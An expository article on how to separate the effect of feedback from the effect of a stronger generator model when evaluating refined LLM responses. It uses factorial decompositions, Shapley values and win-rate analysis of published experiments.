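# Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of a stronger model when comparing refined responses

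## Drafts, feedback, revisions and judges

Response refinement means giving a large language model an earlier answer to a request, usually with feedback on that answer, and asking for a better one. Researchers use it to repair individual answers and to produce training examples for other models. Experiments often find that the new answer is better than the old one, but in many of them the new answer also comes from a newer, stronger model. The improvement then has at least two possible sources, the feedback and the stronger model, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it would have occurred without the feedback.

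Suppose a user asks a chatbot for code that plots a shop's monthly sales. The code works, but the chart's vertical axis has no label, so the user writes back, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The complaint is an example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a study of how people correct chatbots in passing. Two years later, a researcher finds the conversation in a public archive and gives the request, the code and the complaint to a much newer model. The new chart has a labelled axis, the months in the right order and a readable font, and it comes with a short note on how to change the currency. Almost anyone would prefer the second chart, but the user complained only about the label, and the newer model might have added that without being asked.

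This story has four jobs. A *generator* writes the *draft*, the original response that receives feedback. A *feedback writer*, who is the user here but could be a paid annotator or another model, comments on the draft. The same generator or a different one then writes the revision. Liu and colleagues write the revision as φ(u₁, m₁, u₂), where φ is the revising model, u₁ the request, m₁ the draft and u₂ the user's complaint. A *judge*, human or machine, decides which response is better. One model can do all four jobs, or a different party can do each.

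### How much the feedback gives away

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, covers scores, rankings, written comments and direct edits. Simpler formats are easier to collect but carry less information. For example, rating the chart two stars out of five gives the generator no information about the axis.

Written comments also vary a lot. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant an error in a good answer and then write three comments on it in the style of a user. One comment gives the fix, one only names the problem, and one only says that the answer is wrong. For the chart, these might be "add the label 'Sales in euros' to the vertical axis", "the vertical axis has no label" and "this chart is wrong". Here naming the problem is nearly as good as giving the fix, because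 it makes clear that a label should be added. In one of the paper's examples, though, the planted error removes the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. "This deletes too much" names that problem, but the generator still has to work out which accounts to delete.

Real users seldom explain how to fix a response. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one author's manual review of 300 chatbot conversations. The reviewer dropped non-English and offensive conversations, which left 223, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. Only 18 pointed out an error and added information about it or how to fix it. Another 13 said the answer was wrong without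 adding anything, and 9 were praise. Finding such comments automatically is also hard. On the same conversations, the model used to detect feedback flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, so an experiment that relies on a filter like this will partly test comments that were never feedback.

Some feedback adds a personal requirement rather than pointing out a fault, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and mentions afterwards that it should be vegan. In their 2026 experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real user feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. This distinction matters for separating the effect of feedback from the effect of a stronger model, because a stronger model can guess that a chart needs axis labels but has no way to guess that a particular user wants a vegan recipe.

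Feedback may also change before it reaches the generator. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses one prompt to turn users' replies into rules that state what to do. A second prompt gives a model the question, the old answer and the suggestion, with an instruction to revise the answer accordingly. If a user complained that an axis had no label, the generator would receive an instruction to label the axis, so the model that extracted the rule would have added a fix to a comment that only named a problem.

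### Judges and win rates

Judging whether the new chart is a better answer overall is harder than checking whether it has an axis label, and researchers usually leave that judgment to a program. One option is a *reward model*, which takes a request and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, so that responses people would prefer get higher numbers. Reward models are mainly used to guide the training of chatbots, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, but they can also score two finished charts. The other option is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that receives the request, both responses and some instructions, and writes a verdict.

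Either way, the usual summary is a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one response to another. If a judge prefers the revision on 60 of 100 prompts, the revision's win rate is 60%. Two equally good sets of answers should come out near 50%. A win rate reflects all the differences between the responses together, including the axis label, the font and the note about currency.

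*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most language-model judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that they could prefer longer answers that were no better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) still found an effect of order when four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges were not allowed to declare a tie, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

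Experimenters often shuffle the order at random, which stops position bias from favouring either side. Shuffling also pulls the win rate towards 50%, because the flipped verdicts then split evenly. With the judge that flipped on 53% of pairs, the revision's win rate would only reach about 74% even if every stable verdict went to the revision. A modest win rate can therefore result from a modest improvement or a poor judge.

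### Training on the revisions

Revised answers also serve as training data. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on pairs of requests and desired responses to make it more likely to produce those responses. Lambert lists it as the stage that teaches a model formatting and the basics of following instructions.

When the desired responses come from a stronger model whose abilities the developer wants to pass on, the procedure is called *distillation*, and the stronger model is the *teacher*. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the weaker model can either learn to match the teacher's output predictions or train on text that the teacher wrote. Training the old chatbot on the newer model's charts is an example of the second method. The chatbot will probably get better at charts, but it would probably also have improved if the newer model had drawn its charts without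 seeing any complaint.

### Why a newer model does the rewriting

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to ask the original chatbot to fix its own chart. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not do this because they had no conversation logs for newer models, and the older models in the logs were not good at using feedback. So they had GPT-4o-mini write the new answers for the old conversations, and they added a comparison in which it answered from scratch.

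Logs are scarce because running a chat service costs more than most research groups can pay, and the companies that do run one often keep their users' queries private for competitive reasons (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). Zheng and colleagues set up a free website with 25 models and collected a million conversations between April and August 2023, of which 490,712 were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected another million by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Zheng and colleagues had already argued that the prompts were valuable by themselves, since other models could write new answers to them.

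Newer logs now exist. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* that users of five commercial chatbots had shared publicly, the latest from October 2025. It was still the most recent of the seven public collections that Suh and Chang (2026) compared in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* in October 2026, when it was a year old. Suh and Chang used a version of GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, to sort some of the older conversations by topic. Anyone who pairs public logs with a current model gets a similar age gap.

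Two studies offer evidence on whether older models used feedback poorly. Liu and colleagues compared each old model's answers before and after a complaint, using a reward model that also received the complaint. The later answer won 58% of the time in the LMSYS logs and 74% in WildChat, where the chatbots were GPT models. The LMSYS figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance, but either weak models or vague complaints could explain that. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. They tried refinement with Vicuna-13B, the model that wrote the responses in about half of the LMSYS conversations. Even when they supplied the feedback themselves, Vicuna often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation instead of revising. They used the same prompts as for other models, and they acknowledge that Vicuna might have done better with prompts written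 for it.

### One model in every role

Self-Refine is the best-known experiment in which the same model writes both the draft and the revision. The model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and feedback in its context and no extra training. Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and found an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same model's first answer. The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 improved from 15% to 45% on writing sentences that had to include up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on maths problems. Each model's revisions were compared only with its own first answers, so a stronger generator cannot explain the gains.

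Other explanations remain. Self-Refine produces several answers where the ordinary method produces one, and more attempts mean more chances of a good one. To check this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent answers and compared the refined answer with all of them. Human judges still preferred the refined one. (The judges were members of the research team, who did not know which method had produced which answer.)

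Revising may also help by itself, whatever the feedback says. When asked to make programs run faster, ChatGPT succeeded on 23.9% of programs at the first try and 24.8% after revising with no feedback. Generic feedback such as "improve the efficiency of the code" brought this to 26.0%, and specific feedback to 27.5%. About a quarter of the total gain came without any feedback, but that is only nine of 1,000 programs, so the exact share means little. Feedback made a much larger difference when the task was to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, where the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

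The roles look quite different from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | Draft | Feedback | Revision | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, ChatGPT or GPT-4 | The same model | The same model | Automatic measures, people or GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chatbots in public logs, mostly from 2023 | Users | GPT-4o-mini | A reward model |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors | OpenAI's o3, after Gemini 3 Flash planted an error | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash or the smaller Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

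Madaan and colleagues also ran a small test that departed from their own design, in which Vicuna-13B drafted answers to maths problems and ChatGPT wrote both the feedback and the revisions. Correct answers rose from 24.18% to 40.5%, which they considered a promising sign for combining models in this way. Yet ChatGPT scored 74.8% on the maths task by itself, so discarding Vicuna's drafts would have given much better results. Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT's feedback on maths amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so many wrong drafts could have gone uncorrected. The test had no condition in which ChatGPT revised the drafts without feedback, so the 16-point rise doesn't show whether the feedback helped at all.

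## What a comparison with the original response adds up

The test in which ChatGPT revised Vicuna's drafts changed three things at once. A different model wrote the answer, and it had both a draft to work from and comments on that draft. To separate these changes, we can use Q(generator, draft, feedback) for the average quality of responses written under those conditions, with a dash for anything the generator does not see. Quality can be any score given to a response on its own, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Q(strong, draft, feedback) is the quality of the stronger model's revisions, and Q(weak, –, –) is the quality of the weaker model's first answers, which are the drafts.

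This gives eight combinations, but in two of them the generator sees the feedback without the draft, which rarely makes sense. A generator could follow "it should be vegan" without seeing the first recipe, but it couldn't act on "this chart is wrong" without seeing the chart.

### Three steps from the draft to the revision

A before-and-after comparison measures Q(strong, draft, feedback) − Q(weak, –, –). Two other conditions lie between these, and they divide the difference into three steps:

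| Step | What changes | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The strong model answers the original request instead of the weak one | Q(strong, –, –) − Q(weak, –, –) |
| Draft | The strong model also sees the draft and tries to improve it | Q(strong, draft, –) − Q(strong, –, –) |
| Feedback | The strong model also sees the feedback | Q(strong, draft, feedback) − Q(strong, draft, –) |

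The three rows add up exactly to the before-and-after difference because each middle condition is added once and subtracted once. The first middle condition, Q(strong, –, –), is the *from-scratch control*, and the second, Q(strong, draft, –), is the *no-feedback revision*.

For the sales chart, the generator step covers whatever the newer model does anyway, such as putting the months in order. The draft step covers what the model picks up from the old code, which might be the right column names or a clumsy layout, and only the last step depends on the user's complaint.

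The draft step can be negative, because a generator may keep mistakes in the draft that it would not have made by itself. In the Vicuna test, the generator step was about 50.6 points, the difference in accuracy between ChatGPT's own answers and the drafts. ChatGPT's revisions were only 16.3 points more accurate than the drafts, so the draft and feedback steps together come to −34.3 points. The feedback may have reduced the loss from the drafts or added to it.

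The total alone can't determine the sizes of the three steps. A total of 30 points could be 30 + 0 + 0, where the feedback is useless, or 5 + 0 + 25, where the feedback accounts for most of the gain. It could also be 45 − 25 + 10, where a bad draft cancels much of the stronger model's advantage. Running the same comparison on more prompts only makes the total more precise.

The extra conditions are easy to get, though. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines the effects of several factors by comparing what would happen to the same unit under every combination of them. A patient or a field of wheat gets only one combination, so researchers have to estimate the results of the rest from other patients or fields. A language model can answer the same request under all six sensible conditions, although this takes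 more runs.

Liu and colleagues' from-scratch control isolates the effect of changing the generator. It doesn't separate the effect of seeing the old answer from the effect of the feedback, because the revising model received both at once.

Their results also show why Q should be a score and not a win rate. In the LMSYS logs, GPT-4o-mini's from-scratch answers beat the drafts 81% of the time and its revisions with feedback beat them 89% of the time, according to a reward model that also received the complaint. The difference suggests that the draft and feedback together added 8 points, but in a direct comparison the revisions beat the from-scratch answers only 48% of the time. Win rates against a common opponent need not add up because they ignore how much better the winner was, whereas average scores do because a response keeps the same score whatever it is compared with.

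### The same four numbers, split two ways

In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the small generator (Qwen3-8B) and the large one (Gemini 3 Flash) revised the same drafts, with and without feedback. The figures below are for comments that gave the fix. The main measure is the *resolution rate*, the share of revisions that fix the specific fault the feedback was about:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Feedback effect |
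|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | +31.6 points |
| Large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | +9.3 points |
| Generator effect | +37.1 points | +14.8 points | |

(The paper's running text has 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model, but two of its tables agree on the figures used here. Either pair leads to the same conclusions.)

The *feedback effect* is the difference between revising with and without feedback when the generator and draft stay the same. The *generator effect* is the difference between two generators with the same inputs. An unrevised draft still contains its planted error, so its resolution rate is zero. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a gain of 95.6 points for the large model with feedback, but the same model gains 86.3 points without feedback.

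The experiment had no from-scratch control, so it cannot measure the draft step. But every condition used the same drafts, which leaves only the generator and the feedback to explain the 46.4 points between the lowest rate and the highest. One way to explain them is to switch to the large model first and then add feedback:

46.4 = 37.1 (generator) + 9.3 (feedback)

The other is to give the small model feedback first and then switch to the large one:

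46.4 = 31.6 (feedback) + 14.8 (generator)

Both sums are correct, but feedback accounts for 20% of the gap in the first and 68% in the second. Someone could therefore quote this experiment accurately either to play feedback down or to promote it.

The two answers differ because of the *interaction*, the amount by which the feedback effect differs between generators. Here it is 9.3 − 31.6 = −22.3 points. Subtracting the generator effects gives the same number, 14.8 − 37.1. (Dasgupta and colleagues halve this difference in their definition, so a paper that follows them would report −11.15.)

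Economists have the same problem when they ask how much of a wage gap comes from workers' qualifications and how much from what employers pay for those qualifications. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proved that the order of the steps makes no difference if and only if every interaction is zero. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) covers the same problem for a bank that changes several inputs to a forecast and wants to know which of them moved the result. Replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole change, but an input's share can depend heavily on the order.

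Biewen reports the effect of each factor by itself and lists the interaction separately instead of including it in either share. Here that gives 46.4 = 37.1 + 31.6 − 22.3. This split does not depend on the order of the steps, but it does depend on the starting point. Counted back from the large model with feedback, the same gap is 14.8 + 9.3 + 22.3, and the interaction changes sign.

### Interaction depends on the scale

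The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback, so feedback could add at most 13.7 points. Even if the model had used every comment perfectly, its gain would have been less than half of the small model's. The interaction of −22.3 points therefore doesn't show that the large model makes poor use of feedback.

Another measure is the share of remaining failures that feedback removes. For the small model, failures fell from 50.8% to 19.2%, so feedback removed about 62% of them. For the large model they fell from 13.7% to 4.4%, a reduction of about 68%. By this measure the large model gained slightly more. The table adds two other common measures, one of which uses the odds of success, meaning the number of fixed errors for every unfixed one:

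| How to measure the feedback effect | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to the resolution rate | 31.6 | 9.3 |
| Resolution rate multiplied by | 1.64 | 1.11 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Share of failures removed | 62% | 68% |

The difference between 62% and 68% probably doesn't mean much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted four kinds of error. The large model removed a larger share of its failures on reversed causes and missing details, while the small model removed a larger share on swapped names and inverted logic. In points, the small model gained more on all four.

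The two models differ more in the data from real conversations. With feedback, the large model's resolution rate rose from about 70% to 89%, and the small model's rose from about 26% to 53%. The small model gained more points, 27 against 19, but feedback removed 63% of the large model's failures and only 36% of the small model's. These rates are less reliable because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators there.

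Whether an interaction is positive or negative can depend on whether one adds or multiplies effects, an issue epidemiologists have argued about for decades. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use the example of smoking and asbestos. In the data they cite, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The interaction is positive if one adds the effects, because the two exposures together raised the risk by about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. But it is negative if one multiplies them, because both exposures together multiplied the risk by 41, and the separate effects would multiply to about 52.

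They also point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Finding that feedback and generator interact therefore means little unless the scale is named. The exception is a *crossover*, where feedback helps one generator and harms another, because changing the scale can't turn a loss into a gain. Feedback could in principle do harm. When it said only that the answer was wrong, Gemini's resolution rate on reversed causes fell from 84.8% to 79.6%, although that is about five answers in a hundred and could be chance.

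The choice of scale also affects how much the order matters. Failures fall from 50.8% to 4.4% in all. If we measure each step by the proportion of failures it removes, and use logarithms so that successive reductions add up, feedback accounts for 46% of the total reduction on this scale when the generator changes first and 40% when feedback comes first. This range is much narrower than 20% to 68% because feedback removed similar proportions of both models' failures.

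VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both kinds of measure, but they prefer differences for deciding where to spend a limited resource. Suppose a company runs both models and can pay people to comment on 1,000 drafts. At the rates in the experiment, commenting on the small model's drafts would fix about 316 more errors than giving no feedback, while commenting on the large model's drafts would fix about 93 more. The share of failures removed is higher for the large model, so choosing by that measure would send the comments to the wrong model. That share is more useful for judging how well a generator uses help when it needs it, as long as feedback rarely spoils answers that would have been right anyway.

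### Averaging over the orders

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to use all of them. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Let the members join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, repeat this for every possible order, and give each member the average. For n members, the share of member i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

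where S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is what a group earns. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two members there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

- Feedback: ½ × 31.6 + ½ × 9.3 = 20.45 points
- Generator: ½ × 37.1 + ½ × 14.8 = 25.95 points

This *Shapley value* attributes about 20 of the 46.4 points to feedback and 26 to the generator. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) find in a similar case that two interacting factors each receive half of the interaction. The same is true here, where adding half of the interaction (−11.15 of −22.3) to the small model's feedback effect of 31.6 gives 20.45. With two factors, the Shapley value is also what Dasgupta and colleagues call a main effect, the average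 effect of one factor over both settings of the other.

The case for the rule is that it is the only one with all four properties listed in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). The shares add up to the total. Two members who contribute the same to every group get the same share, and a member who never contributes gets nothing. If the venture has two sources of income, dividing each separately and adding each member's shares gives the same result as dividing the sum.

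Biewen objects to dividing up a joint result at all. If two people can only achieve something together, he argues, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. Refinement can come close to this. Suppose an old model ignores comments, as Vicuna often did, and a user wants a vegan recipe but didn't say so in the request. The old model fails with or without the comment, and the new model fails without it because nothing in the request tells it the recipe should be vegan. Only the new model with the comment succeeds. The Shapley value gives the new model and the comment half the credit each, although neither would have led to a vegan recipe without the other.

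The average also depends on which factors are on the list. If the draft counts as a third factor, there are six possible orders, but feedback on a draft cannot come before the draft. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes a version of the Shapley value for such cases, which Faigle and Kern introduced in 1992 and which averages only over the possible orders. Three remain:

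- generator, draft, feedback
- draft, generator, feedback
- draft, feedback, generator

The large model receives feedback in the first two and the small model receives it in the last, so feedback's share is (9.3 + 9.3 + 31.6) / 3, or about 16.7 points. Adding the draft to the list lowers feedback's share by almost 4 points, even though the resolution rates are unchanged.

### When one order is the right one

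*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order over another, but a practical decision often does. A developer who will use the large model anyway, and is deciding whether to collect feedback, should expect feedback to add 9.3 points. The 31.6 points would only be available with a model the developer won't use. The three-step table follows the order that fits this decision, changing the generator first and adding feedback last.

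Someone who can only run the small model, perhaps because the data must stay on a laptop, should expect 31.6 points from feedback. For a company that already receives plenty of feedback and is considering an upgrade, the relevant figure is the 14.8-point difference between the two models with feedback. Nobody in these situations would gain 20 points from feedback, since neither model in the experiment did.

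An average makes more sense when both generators will be in use, but the weights don't have to be equal. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the Shapley value as one member of a larger family, in which each order has some probability. The Shapley value gives all orders the same probability, while a single-order answer gives one order a probability of 1. If a service sends 90% of its requests to the large model and 10% to the small one, the average gain from feedback is 0.9 × 9.3 + 0.1 × 31.6, or about 11.5 points.

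A developer doesn't always need to separate the two effects. One who has the small model without feedback, and can afford either feedback or the large model but not both, only has to compare 80.8% (with feedback) and 86.3% (with the large model). If the two options cost the same, the large model is the better choice on these drafts, by 5.5 points.

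## Regenerating from scratch with the stronger model

Liu and colleagues used complaints from real users and included the from-scratch control that the planted-error experiment lacked. If the stronger model's fresh answers are as good as its revisions, the draft and the feedback together gave no net benefit.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used exchanges from the LMSYS and WildChat logs. Each exchange consists of a user's request, the chatbot's answer, the user's next message and the chatbot's reply to that. From each log they took 1,000 exchanges in which GPT-4o-mini classified the user's next message as a complaint, and another 1,000 at random. People mostly visited the LMSYS site to try out chatbots, so its requests are shorter and often odd, while WildChat users more often wanted help with everyday tasks.

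GPT-4o-mini was also the stronger generator. For each request that led to a complaint, it wrote one revised answer and one from scratch. The comparison also included the old chatbot's own reply to the complaint, which was already in the log.

The judge was the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and the response with the higher score won. Liu and colleagues ran it once with the request, the complaint and the response, and once with only the request and the response. The judge never received the draft alongside a new answer, so it could check for a labelled axis if the user had asked for one, but a complaint like "this chart is wrong" would give it very little to check.

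The table gives the share of exchanges on which the first response beat the second:

| First response against second | LMSYS, complaint shown to judge | LMSYS, not shown | WildChat, complaint shown to judge | WildChat, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against draft, random exchanges | – | 88% | – | 88% |
| From scratch against draft | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Revision against draft | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
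| Revision against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Revision against old chatbot's follow-up | 81% | 81% | 70% | 71% |
| Old chatbot's follow-up against draft | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers written from scratch, without feedback, were about as good overall as the revisions. In direct comparisons, the revision won 48% of the time on LMSYS, which is a tie, since chance alone can move such a figure by about three points. On WildChat it won 44%, a small loss that is probably not due to chance. A study that compared revisions only with drafts would have missed this, because the revisions' win rates of 89% and 84% against the drafts look like strong evidence for feedback.

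The revisions did much worse when the judge wasn't shown the complaint. On WildChat they lost to the drafts they revised. Some of this is expected, because a vegan recipe isn't a better answer to someone who asked for any pasta recipe. A good reply to a follow-up can also be a bad answer to the original request. If a user asks what one line of a program does, the reply should explain that line and needn't repeat the program. The old chatbots' follow-ups show the same pattern, falling from 58% to 25% on LMSYS and from 74% to 29% on WildChat.

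The two ways of scoring also rule out one explanation for the tie, which is that GPT-4o-mini ignored the complaints. Showing the judge the complaint raised the revision's win rate against the from-scratch answer by 29 points on LMSYS and 35 on WildChat. The revisions must have responded to the complaints to gain that much, but this was only enough to bring them roughly level. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the judge was at fault.)

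Comparing GPT-4o-mini's revisions with the old chatbots' follow-ups gives the clearest evidence of a generator effect. Both were written with access to the request, the draft and the complaint, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions won 81% of the time on LMSYS and 70% on WildChat.

### Why the win rates cannot be subtracted

On LMSYS, the 8-point gap between the revision's 89% win rate over the draft and the from-scratch answer's 81% is very weak evidence of which new answer is better. Both beat the draft on at least 70 of every 100 requests (89 + 81 − 100), and when the draft loses to both, that doesn't show which of them is better. These win rates are consistent with the revision beating the from-scratch answer on as few as 8 requests in 100 or on all of them.

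The *Bradley-Terry model* gives a single prediction by making a strong assumption, that each method has one fixed strength and the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of strengths. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use it to predict how two models should compare from their results against a third. If A and B have both played C, then

odds(A beats B) = odds(A beats C) / odds(B beats C)

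where the odds are the number of wins for every loss. The revision's odds against the draft are 0.89 / 0.11, or 8.09, and the from-scratch answer's are 0.81 / 0.19, or 4.26. Dividing gives 1.90, which corresponds to a win rate of 1.90 / 2.90, or 65.5%.

So even if the model were exactly right, subtraction would mislead. A gap of 8 points means different things at different heights:

- 58% and 50% against the draft imply 58% head to head.
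- 89% and 81% imply 65.5%.
- 98% and 90% imply about 84%.

A very weak draft pushes both win rates towards 100%, where a large difference in strength shows up as only a few points.

The observed figure was 48%, far below 65.5%. Sampling error is too small to account for this, since with 1,000 exchanges it would move the prediction by roughly six points in either direction. Nor is the Bradley-Terry model generally bad at describing these data. The same formula gives eight predictions from the results against the drafts, and seven of them are within about five points of what Liu and colleagues observed:

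| Comparison | Complaint shown: predicted | Complaint shown: observed | Not shown: predicted | Not shown: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision against from scratch, LMSYS | 65.5% | 48% | 20% | 19% |
| Revision against from scratch, WildChat | 39% | 44% | 9% | 9% |
| Revision against follow-up, LMSYS | 85% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Revision against follow-up, WildChat | 65% | 70% | 68% | 71% |

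The exception probably arises because neither method has one fixed strength, and each does well on different requests. Inconsistent judging can't explain it, because a reward model gives each answer its own score and so can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same request. Xu and colleagues found that language-model judges sometimes do this. GPT-4-Turbo did it on 4% to 8% of requests, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

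Here is one way to arrange 100 requests that reproduces all three LMSYS win rates (89%, 81% and 48%):

| Best | Middle | Worst | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Draft | From scratch | 19 |
| Revision | From scratch | Draft | 29 |
| From scratch | Revision | Draft | 41 |
| From scratch | Draft | Revision | 11 |

Other arrangements would fit too, but in this one the from-scratch answer is riskier than the revision. It is the best of the three on 52 requests and the worst on 19, whereas the revision is the worst on only 11. This could happen if many requests were vague. GPT-4o-mini would usually write a better answer than the old chatbot, but it would occasionally misunderstand a request that a draft with a complaint attached would have clarified. Feedback would then help on some requests even though the overall result is a tie.

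A direct comparison also makes better use of the data. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the common opponent and found that the strongest and weakest gave the least reliable rankings. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not distinguish the other models. They recommend comparing three or fewer systems directly, and calculate that 617 comparisons with a clear winner give an 80% chance of detecting a method whose true win rate is 55%. Liu and colleagues had 1,000, so they would probably have detected a modest advantage for the revisions.

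### Complaints select bad drafts

The drafts that users complained about tend to be worse than the old chatbots' usual work. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same chatbot will answer the same request better on some tries than on others, and users are more likely to complain about the bad tries. A new answer hasn't been singled out for being bad, so it will tend to look better even if the same chatbot writes it without seeing the complaint. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

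The effect can be large. Suppose users complained about exactly the worst quarter of the answers a chatbot might give to each request. On average, a draft they complained about would beat only 12.5% of the chatbot's possible answers, so a second try by the same chatbot would beat the draft 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini beat the drafts about as often, but the second try uses neither a stronger model nor feedback. More generally, if complaints fall evenly on the worst fraction q of answers, a second try wins with probability 1 − q/2.

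The random exchanges provide a check on this. Nobody picked these drafts for being bad, yet GPT-4o-mini's from-scratch answers beat them 88% of the time on both logs. Selection of unusually bad drafts can't explain that result, so according to this judge GPT-4o-mini was better than the old chatbots. On requests where users had complained about the draft, with the judge again seeing only the request, GPT-4o-mini won 86% of the time for LMSYS and 90% for WildChat. If selection had a strong effect, both rates should have been clearly above 88%.

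One reason they weren't may be that the filter for complaints hardly worked. Liu and colleagues labelled some conversations by hand, and only 30% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini had marked as negative feedback were negative. The precision and recall figures published with that result imply that about a quarter of all the messages were negative, so the filter was only slightly better than picking messages at random. It was no better than random selection at detecting feedback of any kind, since people had identified feedback in 61% of the messages it flagged and in 67% of all messages. The "complaint" set may therefore be quite similar to the random one. With a better filter, regression to the mean would become a bigger problem.

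Choosing drafts that drew complaints also affects which requests are included. On a measure that averages seven aspects of prompt quality, the complained-about LMSYS requests scored 0.231 and the random ones 0.311. The complained-about requests were, among other things, less specific. On WildChat the two groups scored almost the same (0.317 and 0.314). A vague request can lead to a complaint even if the draft was a lucky one, and the stronger model faces the same vagueness when it starts from scratch. On LMSYS this could have offset some of its advantage from competing against unlucky drafts.

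There is no condition in which the old chatbot answers the complained-about requests again without seeing the complaint, and the random exchanges can't substitute for one. This matters most for the old chatbots' own follow-ups. By the formula above, a second try alone could explain their 58% on LMSYS if users never complained about the best 16% of answers. It could explain the 74% on WildChat only if complaints were confined to about the worse half of answers. That seems unlikely because complaints are such a poor filter, so the WildChat chatbots probably did make some use of what users told them.

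### The revision also saw the draft

Both of GPT-4o-mini's answers were new, so regression to the mean doesn't directly favour one over the other. But the revision used the draft as well as the complaint, and a draft can limit improvement by keeping the new answer close to the old one, which researchers call *anchoring*. The tie on LMSYS could mean that neither the draft nor the complaint mattered, or that useful complaints made up for harmful drafts.

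Anchoring is easiest to measure in code. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave small models up to eight more attempts at short Python problems they had failed. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the models started from scratch each time. Showing models the failed program and telling them only that it was wrong lowered the final success rate by 6.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. The loss for a 7-billion-parameter model was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

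Longer prompts did not cause the loss, since adding solved programs from other problems made no measurable difference. Across six versions of the models, the loss was largest where first attempts were worst, with a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt accuracy and the effect of seeing the failed program. Six points are few, but Verma's explanation that anchoring does more harm when the draft is worse makes sense. Selection can therefore affect the comparison between the two new answers after all. If users complain about unusually bad drafts, the revising model has to work from those drafts, while the from-scratch model does not receive them.

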